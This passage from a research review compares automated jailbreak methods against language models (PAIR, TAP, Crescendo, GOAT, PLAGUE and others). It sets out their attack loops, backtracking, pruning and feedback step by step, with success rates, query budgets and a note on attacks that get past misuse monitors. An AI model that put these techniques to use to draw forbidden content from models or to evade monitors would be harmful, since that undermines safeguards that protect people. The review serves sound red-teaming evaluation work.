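Google researchers later ran a control of this kind on a similar method, in an appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on classifiers that monitor a model for misuse. They gave an attacker up to ten tries at each request. After each try, the attacker's history included whether the prompt had got past the monitor and whether the target had complied. They ran the procedure 20 times on each of 100 requests. To estimate what repetition would achieve, they applied the formula for independent attempts to the success rate of the first tries.

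Across all 100 requests, repeating the first try beat the adaptive procedure at every length from two to ten tries, so the researchers dropped revision from their main experiments. Repetition still did better after they improved the attacker's instructions and raised the success rate of a single try from 20% to 26%. The last version they tested, which also gave the attacker a few successes and failures from other runs, beat repetition by a negligible margin.

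An estimate from 20 runs is rough, but a noisy success rate makes the formula understate, on average, what repetition would achieve, which strengthens the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one attacker and one monitored system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* presents the result as compatible with PAIR's, since Chao and colleagues never made the comparison. But the result does put the burden of proof on anyone who credits PAIR's success to its revisions.

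Revising a prompt seems to work better when the attacker gets more detailed feedback than a refusal. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) describes an attack guided by a loss, a number computed from the target model's word probabilities that falls as the desired reply becomes more likely. A second model compares several prompts by their losses and writes advice for the attacker. The lowest loss kept falling until about the tenth iteration, and the method found more successes in late iterations than earlier methods did.

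In the same paper, the researchers tested the feedback directly by giving the prompts to the advising model in reverse order. This reversed the meaning of the advice, and the success rate fell. Extra tries can't explain the drop, since only the content of the feedback had changed. The finding agrees with Kaneko and Baldwin's result that attackers need far fewer queries when they can see word probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

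Running more series also helps if they start from different instructions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR with one series at a time and varied the template for the attacker's instructions. With up to three prompts per series, all the tested variants together covered 19 percentage points more of the test set than the best single template on Mistral-7B, and 18 more on Qwen3-0.6B. Some of that gain must come from the extra queries that several runs use. The size of the benefit also depends on the setup. When Chao and colleagues ran each of PAIR's three sets of instructions alone on Vicuna, the best one found 82 of the 88 successes.

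### How TAP searches a tree of prompts

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tried to fix two faults they had found in PAIR. All of PAIR's series begin with the same history, so many of the first prompts use nearly the same idea, and 30 series amount to fewer than 30 different attempts. Most of the attacker's prompts also drifted off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for the forbidden thing. One off-topic prompt in the attacker's history made the next more likely to be off-topic too, so a longer record of failures could make the attacker worse.

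Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), keeps several prompts in play at once. Each round has five steps:

1. The attacker writes four revisions of every prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards the revisions that have gone off-topic, before the target sees them.
3. The target receives each remaining prompt in a new conversation.
4. The evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the search.
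5. If more than ten prompts remain, TAP keeps the ten with the highest scores, along with their histories.

For the target that must not say "blue", the attacker might write three questions about the colours of things and one about the depth of the sea. The evaluator discards the question about the sea. If one reply is a flat refusal and another describes a sapphire as "the colour of a clear sky", the refusal might score 1 and the description 6, whereas PAIR's judge would have given both a 0.

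The ceiling on queries follows from the settings. The first round can send 4 prompts and the second 16. From then on, ten surviving prompts with four revisions each give 40 per round, so ten rounds allow

$$4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340.$$

Mehrotra and colleagues give the simpler bound of $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$. On GPT-4, TAP used 28.8 queries on average, less than a tenth of either figure, partly because it stops at the first success. On Llama 2, it succeeded on only 4% of behaviours but still averaged just 66.4 queries, so failed searches averaged at most about 69. Stopping early can't explain the savings in those searches, which come from discarding prompts before they reach the target. The attacker still has to generate the discarded prompts and the evaluator has to assess them, but a count of target queries leaves out both steps.

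### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the methods on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an older test set. Both methods used Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. These scores are also dated, since the target models were released no later than May 2024. The query counts are averages over all requests, including those where the attack failed, so they aren't comparable with the "queries per success" that Chao and colleagues reported.

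| Target | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
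| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all nine targets and used fewer queries on six of them, but the two methods had different query limits. PAIR failed on every behaviour with Llama 2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries, which implies that its limit was 60, compared with 340 for TAP. At that limit, the 20 behaviours where PAIR failed on GPT-4 would account for 24 of the 39.6 queries it averaged there. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged almost twice PAIR's limit, so its 36-point lead there is little evidence of which method uses queries more efficiently.

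GPT-4 both guided the searches and judged whether they had succeeded, and it wrongly counted 13% of failures as successes. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was still 18% higher than PAIR's by their labels, a smaller lead than the 40 points in the table.

### What branching and discarding contribute

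Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of TAP, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The discarding step selects prompts without feedback from the target, because the evaluator only compares each new prompt with the original request. The reduction in queries is better supported than the drop in success, since 12 points on a test set of 50 is only six behaviours. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that success fell because off-topic prompts can take up all ten places and push out the useful ones.

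The test without branching is harder to interpret. Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the chain of revisions 40 times for each behaviour and counted a success if any repeat worked, so this test compared the tree with many chains rather than one. Those chains seem to have been too short to allow much revision. Even if the failed behaviours had used up all the queries, they would have averaged about 64 each, or 1.6 per chain out of a possible ten. Most chains must have ended almost at once, probably because a chain with one prompt per step cannot continue if the evaluator discards that prompt.

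The 36-point gap is too large to be chance, and wider search alone can't explain it. With a tree, the search can continue after a bad revision, the evaluator can choose between several replies, and the attacker can get far enough to learn from later replies. Only the last two advantages depend on the target's replies, and the experiment changes all three together. A cleaner test of the effect of feedback would keep the tree and the discarding step but hide the replies and scores from the attacker.

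### Results on newer models

PAIR's standing has changed since 2023. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses PAIR after its attacker's unrevised prompts failed, and describes it as neither the weakest method available nor one of the strongest.

In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave both methods ten queries for each of 100 AdvBench requests, with Mixtral as the attacker. Each method had to settle on one prompt, and a separate classifier judged only the reply to that prompt. This rule is stricter than counting a success anywhere in the search.

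| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 67% |
| Average of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 58.8% | 72.6% |

PAIR still had its 30 series, and Tan and colleagues scored the first ten queries of the longer run. If every series sends its first prompt before any sends a second, those ten queries are all first prompts, and the PAIR column measures the method without feedback. TAP sends at most four prompts before it begins to revise, so TAP's lead could come from feedback, from discarding off-topic prompts, or from both.

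TAP's lead over PAIR also depends on the attacker model. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the open models, TAP beat PAIR by 76% to 57% with Mixtral as the attacker. When Tan and colleagues substituted Vicuna 13B, TAP fell to 32% and PAIR to 37%, putting PAIR ahead.

Tan and colleagues' own method gives the attacker more detailed feedback. Its judge rates several aspects of each reply, such as how completely it answers the request, and the software turns the ratings into a score and a sentence of advice. The method's success rate averaged 84.4% on the five open models and reached 19% on Claude Haiku 5.5. These results are consistent with richer feedback helping, but the method also switches strategy when a series stalls and restarts from the best result so far, and Tan and colleagues did not test these parts separately. Raising the budget from 10 to 40 queries increased the average on the open models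 only to 86.8%, but on Claude Haiku 5.5 the method's success rate rose to 31% and TAP's rose to 25%.

Those targets are small or inexpensive models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested larger Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. PAIR ran 8 series of up to 12 prompts each, for at most 96 queries. TAP ran three rounds with three revisions per prompt and a width of four, which allows $3 + 9 + 12 = 24$ queries. A third method sent a single reworded request and used no feedback.

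| Target | PAIR | TAP | Single rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 8.8% | 7.6% |

PAIR covered only part of the test set, so the first two columns aren't directly comparable. In the three categories of harm where both methods attacked the same number of requests on Fable 5, PAIR had 156 confirmed successes and TAP had 117. With four times TAP's query limit, PAIR's deeper series could find more than TAP's small tree did.

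TAP's successes again came early. The first round can send only 3 of the 24 prompts, all before the attacker has read any reply, yet it produced 247 of the 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 on Fable 5.1. The single rewording came within about a percentage point of the whole tree search on Fable 5.1. The gap was much wider on Fable 5, but repetition alone might produce a gap of that size. If every request were equally hard, 24 independent tries at 0.42% each would succeed on 9.6% of requests, nearly twice TAP's rate. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, and Franco did not measure it.

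Part of the difference between the models comes from how often they reply. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and single-rewording attempts combined. Among TAP attempts that got a non-empty response, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model and scorer for the Fable 5.1 tests, so the 12.1% figure also reflects those changes.

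Only 15.5% of the apparent successes from PAIR's long searches on Opus 4.8 survived review by the panel of judges, compared with 54.4% of TAP's. In a study with a single judge, most of those false alarms would have counted as successes. Here they counted as failures, and each one stopped a search that still had queries left and might have found a real success.

Researchers have also adapted TAP to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports an average success rate of 4.5% on GPT-5 when TAP searched for a separate text for each task, and 4.7% when it searched for texts that would work across many tasks. The second version succeeded at least once on 30.0% of the task pairs, about twice as many as the first. Since the average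 rates were nearly the same, the second version had found more weaknesses but exploited them less reliably.

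## Tests of methods that adapt within one conversation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, carried out the Crescendo attack by hand and then automated it. A Crescendo conversation opens with a harmless question on the topic of the forbidden request, then moves towards the request in small steps that build on the target's replies. Later papers use Crescendo as a baseline for attacks within a conversation, much as they use PAIR for single prompts.

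### How Crescendo works

In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the messages and also does all the judging. Each round goes through these steps:

1. The attacker reads the request, its record of the conversation and the latest reply. It summarises the reply and writes the next message.
2. The target receives the message together with the conversation so far, and replies.
3. A judge checks whether the target refused or a content filter blocked the exchange.
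4. After a refusal, the software deletes the message from the target's history. The attacker's record keeps it, marked as refused, and the next round starts from the same point in the conversation.
5. After any other reply, the exchange stays in the target's history. A judge decides whether the reply is a success and gives it a score from 0 to 100, and both results go into the attacker's record.

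Another judge checks the reasoning behind each success decision. Russinovich and colleagues added it because GPT-4 sometimes classified a task as completed but did not mark the reply as a success, on the grounds that doing so would break its safety rules.

The standard setting is ten independent runs of up to ten rounds. In the published algorithm, a refused message uses up a round, so the budget is 100 queries per behaviour. But the software may count refusals separately. One experiment allowed 20 refusals in a run of ten rounds, a limit that could never be reached if each refusal used up a round. With separate counting, the standard limit of ten refusals per run would raise the budget to 200 queries.

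With GPT-4 as the target, 63.2% of runs on 100 HarmBench requests succeeded, and 91% of the requests had at least one success in ten runs. If all the requests were equally hard, ten runs at that success rate would have broken practically every one, so the 63.2% average mostly reflects the easier requests.

### Why backtracking makes Crescendo a hybrid

Suppose the target that must not say "blue" has described two stripes of the French flag and then refuses to name the third. The software deletes the refused question, and the attacker tries a different one from the same point. The replies to three such attempts are

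$$M(q \mid H), \quad M(q' \mid H), \quad M(q'' \mid H),$$

where $H$ is the saved conversation about the flag. This is fresh-prompt search in every respect except that each attempt starts from $H$ instead of from an empty conversation. When the target accepts a message, $H$ grows by one exchange and the conversation moves on.

The balance between search and conversation in a Crescendo run depends on how often the target refuses. A run against a target that never refuses is an ordinary ten-turn conversation. If the target refuses everything, the history stays empty and the run becomes a series of ten revised prompts, much like a long series in PAIR. Crescendo's success rate therefore mixes the two approaches in proportions that vary from model to model.

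Russinovich and colleagues tested how much backtracking helped against GPT-4 on 15 tasks, allowing 0, 5 or 10 deletions per run. The effect varied widely, with one task succeeding in every run even without backtracking and another becoming difficult. Doubling the rounds to 20 only partly made up for the lack of backtracking. Adding messages therefore helped less than removing refusals, as one would expect if a refusal in the transcript makes the next one more likely.

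Backtracking also requires some control over the transcript. A tester using a programming interface can supply any history, and some chat websites let users edit an earlier message. When Russinovich and colleagues ran the attack by hand on a website that didn't allow editing, they had to start again instead of backtracking.

### How GOAT works

Before each message, GOAT's attacker model writes an observation about the latest reply, a reflection on how far the conversation has come, and a plan for what to send next. The target sees only the message itself. GOAT doesn't backtrack, and it has no separate judge during the conversation, so the attacker has to assess its own progress from the wording of the replies. By Pavlova and colleagues' count, GOAT makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo.

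Because nothing in the loop detects a success, the conversation continues to its turn limit. A judge then scores the replies one at a time.

### GOAT against Crescendo

Pavlova and colleagues compared GOAT with Crescendo on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench. They rewrote Crescendo to use GOAT's attacker, a model trained to help with any request, in place of GPT-4. For each behaviour, they ran ten conversations per method against each of five targets, with at most five attacker messages per conversation. Llama 3 70B judged the replies, and a conversation counted as a success if any reply was unsafe.

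GOAT did better on all five targets, with either one conversation or ten. Over ten conversations, its attack success rate (ASR@10) was 97% on Llama 3.1 8B, 88% on GPT-4-Turbo and 85% on Llama 2 7B.

Ten such conversations can use up to 50 queries. If every behaviour were equally hard, a single prompt that worked 6.8% of the time would also reach 97% in 50 queries, and one that worked 4.2% of the time would reach 88%. Because a single prompt could match the ASR@10 figures with such low success rates, those figures alone are not enough to show that the conversations were needed.

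The five-message limit may be unfair to Crescendo, which works gradually. It is half of Crescendo's usual ten rounds, and refused messages count towards it. Pavlova and colleagues chose it because longer conversations would not fit into the 4,096 tokens (word fragments) that Llama 2 can process at once. They found that Crescendo needed more turns than GOAT to reach its best success rate. They also expected GOAT to do better with more turns on models that can process longer texts.

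Crescendo's own results suggest that the limit explains only part of the gap. Russinovich and colleagues recorded the fewest turns Crescendo needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. It succeeded on 72 of the 75 task-model pairs, and on 67 of those it needed five turns or fewer. These counts come from the best of ten runs, so they are more relevant to ASR@10 than to the success rate of a single conversation, which the limit probably reduces more. The tasks were also different, and the counts may not include refused messages.

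Crescendo can also trail other methods when the turn limit is higher. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, it often came close to its ten-turn limit and still succeeded less often than a trained attacker called MM-Plan. MM-Plan needed five to eight turns on average against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a five-turn limit would have cut off many of its conversations with those models. Zhang and colleagues found that methods differ greatly in how much they depend on extra turns and retries, so the same limit can restrict one method much more than another.

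Counting an attack as successful if it gets an unsafe reply at any turn makes sense for a developer, because that reply does harm even if the next one is safe. The rule also suits an attacker without a judge, which may continue after it has succeeded. But GOAT can make a serious attempt with every message, while Crescendo uses its early messages to prepare. The comparison is a fair test of which method gets an unsafe reply within five messages, but it is weaker evidence about what gradual escalation can achieve.

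The rule also gives the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success would be 4.9% in a five-turn conversation and 39.5% across ten such conversations. Such errors can affect both methods, and they inflate ASR@10 far more than ASR@1.

### What success by turn can show

Pavlova and colleagues also found that success rose considerably when the maximum number of turns increased from one to five. They suggest that the target may become less safe as a conversation grows, and that the attacker has more chances to persist or change its approach. The increase could also come from sending more queries, because each result covers ten conversations, which means 10 queries at one turn and up to 50 at five.

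A cumulative success rate can only rise or stay level. If each message has an independent 10% chance of success, with no feedback or memory, the rate still rises from 10% after one turn to 41% after five.

It is more useful to look at the conversations that have not yet succeeded and ask what share of them succeed at the next turn. Statisticians call this the hazard,

$$h_t = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t),$$

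where $T$ is the turn of the first success. In the example above it stays at 10% throughout. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply the same idea to red-teaming, though they count complete attack strategies instead of turns. With behaviours of unequal difficulty, repetition alone would make the hazard fall, so one that stays level or rises is a sign that the later messages are better than the early ones, or that the target has become easier to break.

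Even a rising hazard would not prove that reading the replies helped, because an attack may leave its most direct request until late. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested an attack that moves through fixed phases, each with its own turn budget, on seven forbidden requests and six models. The success rate was about 29–36% when the attack stopped after the early phases and 97.6% when it ran all of them. But the early phases only explore the target's limits, so stopping there leaves out the messages meant to draw out the forbidden content. A conversation planned in advance with the same order of topics could show the same rise.

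The criterion for those rates was also lenient, since a reply needed to meet only one critical item on a checklist. When replies had to meet all the items, the jury of models judged 66.7–78.6% of full runs successful.

In *PsychJail* (2026), a trained attacker held conversations of up to five turns with four targets. Successful attacks took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on the target, so at least 63% of the successes on every target came from the first message. Most successes of this multi-turn attack therefore needed neither feedback nor memory. The training rewarded early success, so these results are weak evidence of what later turns could do in general.

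Success can also rise over many rounds without a conversation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 simulated office and software tasks. An attacker had up to 15 rounds, but the target started each with an empty history, so this was fresh-prompt search. Programmed checks rather than a language model determined whether an attack had succeeded. Across 945 runs, the success rate rose from 0.3% in the first round to 11.4% by the fifteenth.

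If an attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, fifteen independent repeats would produce a success at most 4.7% of the time, so the rise looks too large to come from repetition alone. However, the first-round rate is based on only three successes. The data are also compatible with a true rate of 0.9%, in which case repetition could produce a success about 13% of the time.

Jain and colleagues therefore ran a direct control on three of the tasks. With 15 attempts per run, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers that could see neither succeeded in none of 36. This is far better evidence that the record of earlier rounds helped than the curve is. It doesn't show how much the replies contributed, because seeing their own earlier messages may also have helped attackers avoid repeating them.

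In another control, letting the target remember earlier rounds lowered the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The attacker kept the same instructions, which were written for a target that starts afresh each round. Adapting them to a continuing conversation lowered the success rate further, to 14.8%. These results show that a target can be harder to break when it remembers failed attempts, and the case for backtracking rests on this assumption.

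### PLAGUE

Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar (2026), in *PLAGUE*, combine a plan with backtracking and detailed feedback. They first posted the work in October 2025. The attack has three phases:

1. The attacker writes a two-step plan, using plans that have worked on similar requests as examples.
2. The software drops the last step and the attacker adapts the remaining one to the conversation. A scoring model grades each reply out of 10, and a score below 7 leads to backtracking.
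3. The attacker then aims at the forbidden request itself, using either GOAT's or Crescendo's way of writing messages. A score below 3 leads to backtracking, and a score above 8 ends the attack.

Every message, including refused ones, counts towards a limit of six. Only one preparatory step remains from the plan, so up to five messages can go to trying different requests in the last phase. PLAGUE is thus a hybrid like Crescendo.

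The headline results are average StrongREJECT scores of 81.4% on OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% on Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025. StrongREJECT gives partial credit for how convincing and specific a reply is. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, was told to choose the higher rating when in doubt. When the same judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, the success rates were 66.2% and 46.7%. Each figure takes the better of two attempts, so the budget is 12 queries per behaviour.

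Bhuiya and colleagues also reran GOAT and Crescendo with the same limits on 200 HarmBench requests, using DeepSeek-R1 as their main attacker model. The table gives the yes-or-no success rates.

| Target | GOAT | Crescendo | PLAGUE with GOAT's last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.5% | 31.3% | 66.2% |
| o1 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 82.5% | 94.2% |
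| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.2% | 35.2% | 31.8% |

GOAT beat Crescendo on three of these targets, but Crescendo was about a point ahead on o1 and 21 points ahead on Opus 4.1. PLAGUE reached its 46.7% on Opus 4.1 only after Bhuiya and colleagues replaced GOAT's last phase with Crescendo's. They made this change after seeing the first result, which gave PLAGUE an extra chance that the baselines did not get.

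To find out which parts mattered, they began with GOAT and added one component at a time.

| Version | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| + backtracking | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| + scores and comments on each reply | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| + a plan | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| + examples of successful plans | 66.2% | 31.8% |

Backtracking added about 11 percentage points on Opus 4.1 and little on o3. Scores and comments added 12 points on o3 and almost nothing on Opus 4.1. With 200 requests, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but these two are larger. They suggest that refusals in the transcript were the bigger obstacle for an attacker on Opus 4.1, while uninformative feedback was the bigger one on o3. The additions were made in a fixed order, so the results could differ if backtracking came last.

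PLAGUE stores plans that work and reuses them as examples on later requests, so queries spent on one behaviour can help with another. The budget of 12 queries per behaviour doesn't account for this help.

Bhuiya and colleagues mention in passing that GOAT did about equally well whether or not its attacker kept a record of the earlier conversation. They ran this baseline without the record to save money. If the finding holds, most of the useful feedback in a short conversation may come from the latest exchange.

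They also varied the turn limit in tests on o3. The last column below gives the estimated score from repeating two-turn attempts, assuming that every attempt has a probability of success equal to the two-turn score, whatever the behaviour.

| Turn limit | PLAGUE's average score | Two-turn attack repeated to use the same number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 68.7% | 59.9% |
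| 6 | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 80.8% | 83.9% |

The score more than doubles between two turns and six, but repetition could account for most of that. The estimate overstates the effect of repetition because behaviours differ in difficulty, and it treats a graded score as a probability, which is not strictly correct. Still, the eight-turn result gives little reason to prefer one long conversation to several short ones. According to Bhuiya and colleagues, the attacker starts to lose track of earlier turns and drifts from its goal in long conversations.

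Their efficiency figures also need careful reading. GOAT averaged 3.25 target calls on Opus 4.1, although it failed on 86% of the requests. If failed attempts had used all six calls, the average would have been above five. Either the average leaves out failures, as PAIR's did, or the scoring model stopped many attempts early by counting them as successes when the final judge did not.

### Other recent attackers

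Attackers no longer need an elaborate procedure. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, so they already plan each message.

The reported success rate of 97.14% pools all 36 pairings of attacker and target. For 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing drew the highest harm rating from three judge models, with up to 360 queries per request across all pairings. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers together succeeded on two requests (2.86%), with up to 40 queries per request. Against DeepSeek-V3, they succeeded on 90%.

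When the requests were sent directly, at most 4.28% received the highest harm rating for any target model. That control used only one message per request, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the number of tries.

The results depended heavily on the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the highest harm rating on 90% of the requests across all targets, and Qwen3 235B on only 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. After a success, Grok 3 Mini kept asking and the average harm rating stayed high. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop asking, so the average fell in later turns even if the target had not recovered.

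Researchers now also test models that can use tools. Talokar and colleagues built STING, in which one model writes a multi-stage plan and another carries it out, adapting its messages after each reply. They allowed up to ten plans of ten turns each, or 100 queries, and Qwen3-Next judged when a stage was complete. On tasks that did not name the tools to use, STING completed a plan for 25.9% of the requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 49.8% against GPT-5.1 and 62.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

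Human reviewers largely agreed with the judge, which was right in 99% of the cases it marked as complete. But completing the attacker's plan is not the same as doing the harmful task, which is scored separately from 0 to 100 based on whether the model called the right tools in the right way. GPT-5.1 averaged 31.4 on this score. Talokar and colleagues found that targets sometimes satisfied a stage from their own knowledge without using a tool. When the tasks did name the tools, GPT-5.1's rate of completed plans fell to 38.6% and its task score rose to 36.7, but both differences are within the margin of error.

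Success on older or weaker models also may not carry over. When Feng and colleagues trained their attacker SEMA-Auto only against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in at most 18.7% of single conversations with safety-hardened frontier models.

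## Comparisons of the two approaches and the effect of query budgets

A few papers have tested single-prompt and conversational attacks on the same behaviours. Their results differ on which approach works better, and much of the difference comes from their choice of query budget, attacker model and judge.

### Crescendo against PAIR

Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo and PAIR ten times each on 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 wrote the messages for both methods and judged the results. They also tested the Contextual Interaction Attack, which uses a planned conversation.

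| Target | Measure | PAIR | Contextual Interaction Attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Average success per run | 40.0% | 35.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | At least one success in ten runs | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | Average success per run | 33.0% | 42.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini Pro | At least one success in ten runs | 80% | 92% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that Crescendo outperforms other methods on GPT-4 by 29–61%, where each percentage is the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. Crescendo's success rate is 16 percentage points higher than PAIR's, or about 40% higher in relative terms.

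On GPT-4, most of Crescendo's advantage over PAIR came from requests that PAIR never broke. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 requests, and PAIR on 38. Counting only the requests that each method broke, about 57% of Crescendo's runs succeeded, compared with 53% of PAIR's. On Gemini Pro the corresponding rates were 83% and 41%, so Crescendo was also much more reliable there.

Russinovich and colleagues gave Crescendo and PAIR the same number of runs but not the same number of queries. Crescendo's ten runs allowed 100 queries, or perhaps 200, depending on how the software counts refusals. They ran PAIR at its default settings but don't say how many queries those allowed. At PAIR's standard 90 queries per run, ten runs would allow 900. Unless the defaults were much smaller than that, PAIR did worse than Crescendo despite having a larger query budget.

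Two other choices may have helped Crescendo. A Crescendo run counted as a success if any of its replies was judged successful, whereas each PAIR run contributed one prompt, picked at random from those with the top score. Using GPT-4 as the attacker may also have put PAIR at a disadvantage. Safety training can make GPT-4 less likely to write attacks, and the forbidden request is more explicit in PAIR's prompts than in Crescendo's questions. PAIR also did worse in Chao and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, another safety-trained attacker.

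### Twenty-five queries for each method

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave the methods nearly equal budgets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* and got a different result. Their fourth method, PAP, picks 25 of 40 ready-made approaches and writes one prompt for each without using any replies.

| Method | Arrangement | Queries per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5 series of 5 prompts | 25 |
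| TAP | 7 prompts, then three rounds of 6 | 25 |
| Crescendo | 3 conversations of 8 rounds | 24 |
| PAP | 25 single prompts without feedback | 25 |

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets on the first 50 HarmBench behaviours. The attackers were open models, and the researchers first removed their safety training so that attackers' refusals would not distort the results. A separate classifier scored every reply afterwards, and a behaviour counted as broken if at least one reply was harmful. This classifier was not used during the attacks, so its false alarms could not end a search early.

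TAP did best overall, and PAIR also beat Crescendo and PAP. Panfilov and colleagues point out that *The Jailbreak Cookbook* (Havaei, Wu and Liu, 2025) also found that TAP did much better than Crescendo. On the more robust targets, however, Crescendo and PAP achieved higher success rates. The conversation may not explain Crescendo's improvement, because PAP improved too and uses neither feedback nor memory. Perhaps revising a refused prompt is less useful when the target refuses almost everything.

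Panfilov and colleagues ran Crescendo on only some of the attacker-target pairs, leaving out the weakest attackers and all closed models. They allowed for this by fitting each method's trend to the pairs that all the methods shared. But the robust targets on which Crescendo led must have been open models, so the finding may not hold for commercial ones.

The choice of attacker model had a large effect. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, they define the capability gap as

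$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The median trend across most targets was

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} \approx 1.73\,\delta - 0.79,$$

where ASR is the success rate of the best attack for each pair. For a target that scores 60%, this predicts a success rate of about 10% with an attacker that scores 40%, 31% with one that scores 60%, and 71% with one that scores 80%. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, so capability is only a rough guide to robustness. Still, two experiments with different attackers could easily differ by more than two methods do.

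Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. This can't be the whole explanation, because Russinovich and colleagues gave PAIR the same attacker. A stronger attacker would explain the reversal only if Crescendo gains more from it than PAIR does, or if GPT-4's safety training held PAIR back.

The judge inside the attack mattered much less. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the model that scored the replies during the search. More capable judges agreed more closely with the outside classifier, but ASR@25 hardly changed. ASR@1, which counts only the judge's top-ranked prompt, rose with the judge's capability. A better judge therefore helped pick out the best prompt but didn't help the attacker write better ones.

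In this version of PAIR the attacker sees every score, so a more accurate judge gives it more accurate feedback. If that makes no difference to ASR@25, the scores probably contribute little, at least for attackers of this size, though the wording of the replies could still help. The result may not extend to TAP, where scores determine which prompts are kept, or to Crescendo, where a judge determines when to backtrack.

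### Why equal queries can mean unequal chances

Every PAIR prompt tries to get the forbidden content, whereas the early messages of a Crescendo conversation usually lead up to that request. Russinovich and colleagues counted turns and found that the first message was enough for only 13 of the 72 successful combinations of task and model, even in the best of ten runs.

If the first two messages of each conversation are preparation, only 18 of Crescendo's 24 queries are real attempts. Assuming that all behaviours are equally hard and attempts are independent, PAIR reaches a 70% success rate if each of its 25 prompts has a 4.7% chance of working, while Crescendo needs a 6.5% chance for each of its 18 later messages. Refusals put Crescendo at a further disadvantage, because in Panfilov and colleagues' version a refused message uses up one of the eight rounds.

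The scoring may also have undercounted Crescendo's successes. The outside classifier judged each reply together with the message that prompted it, so it could miss a harmful answer spread over several replies.

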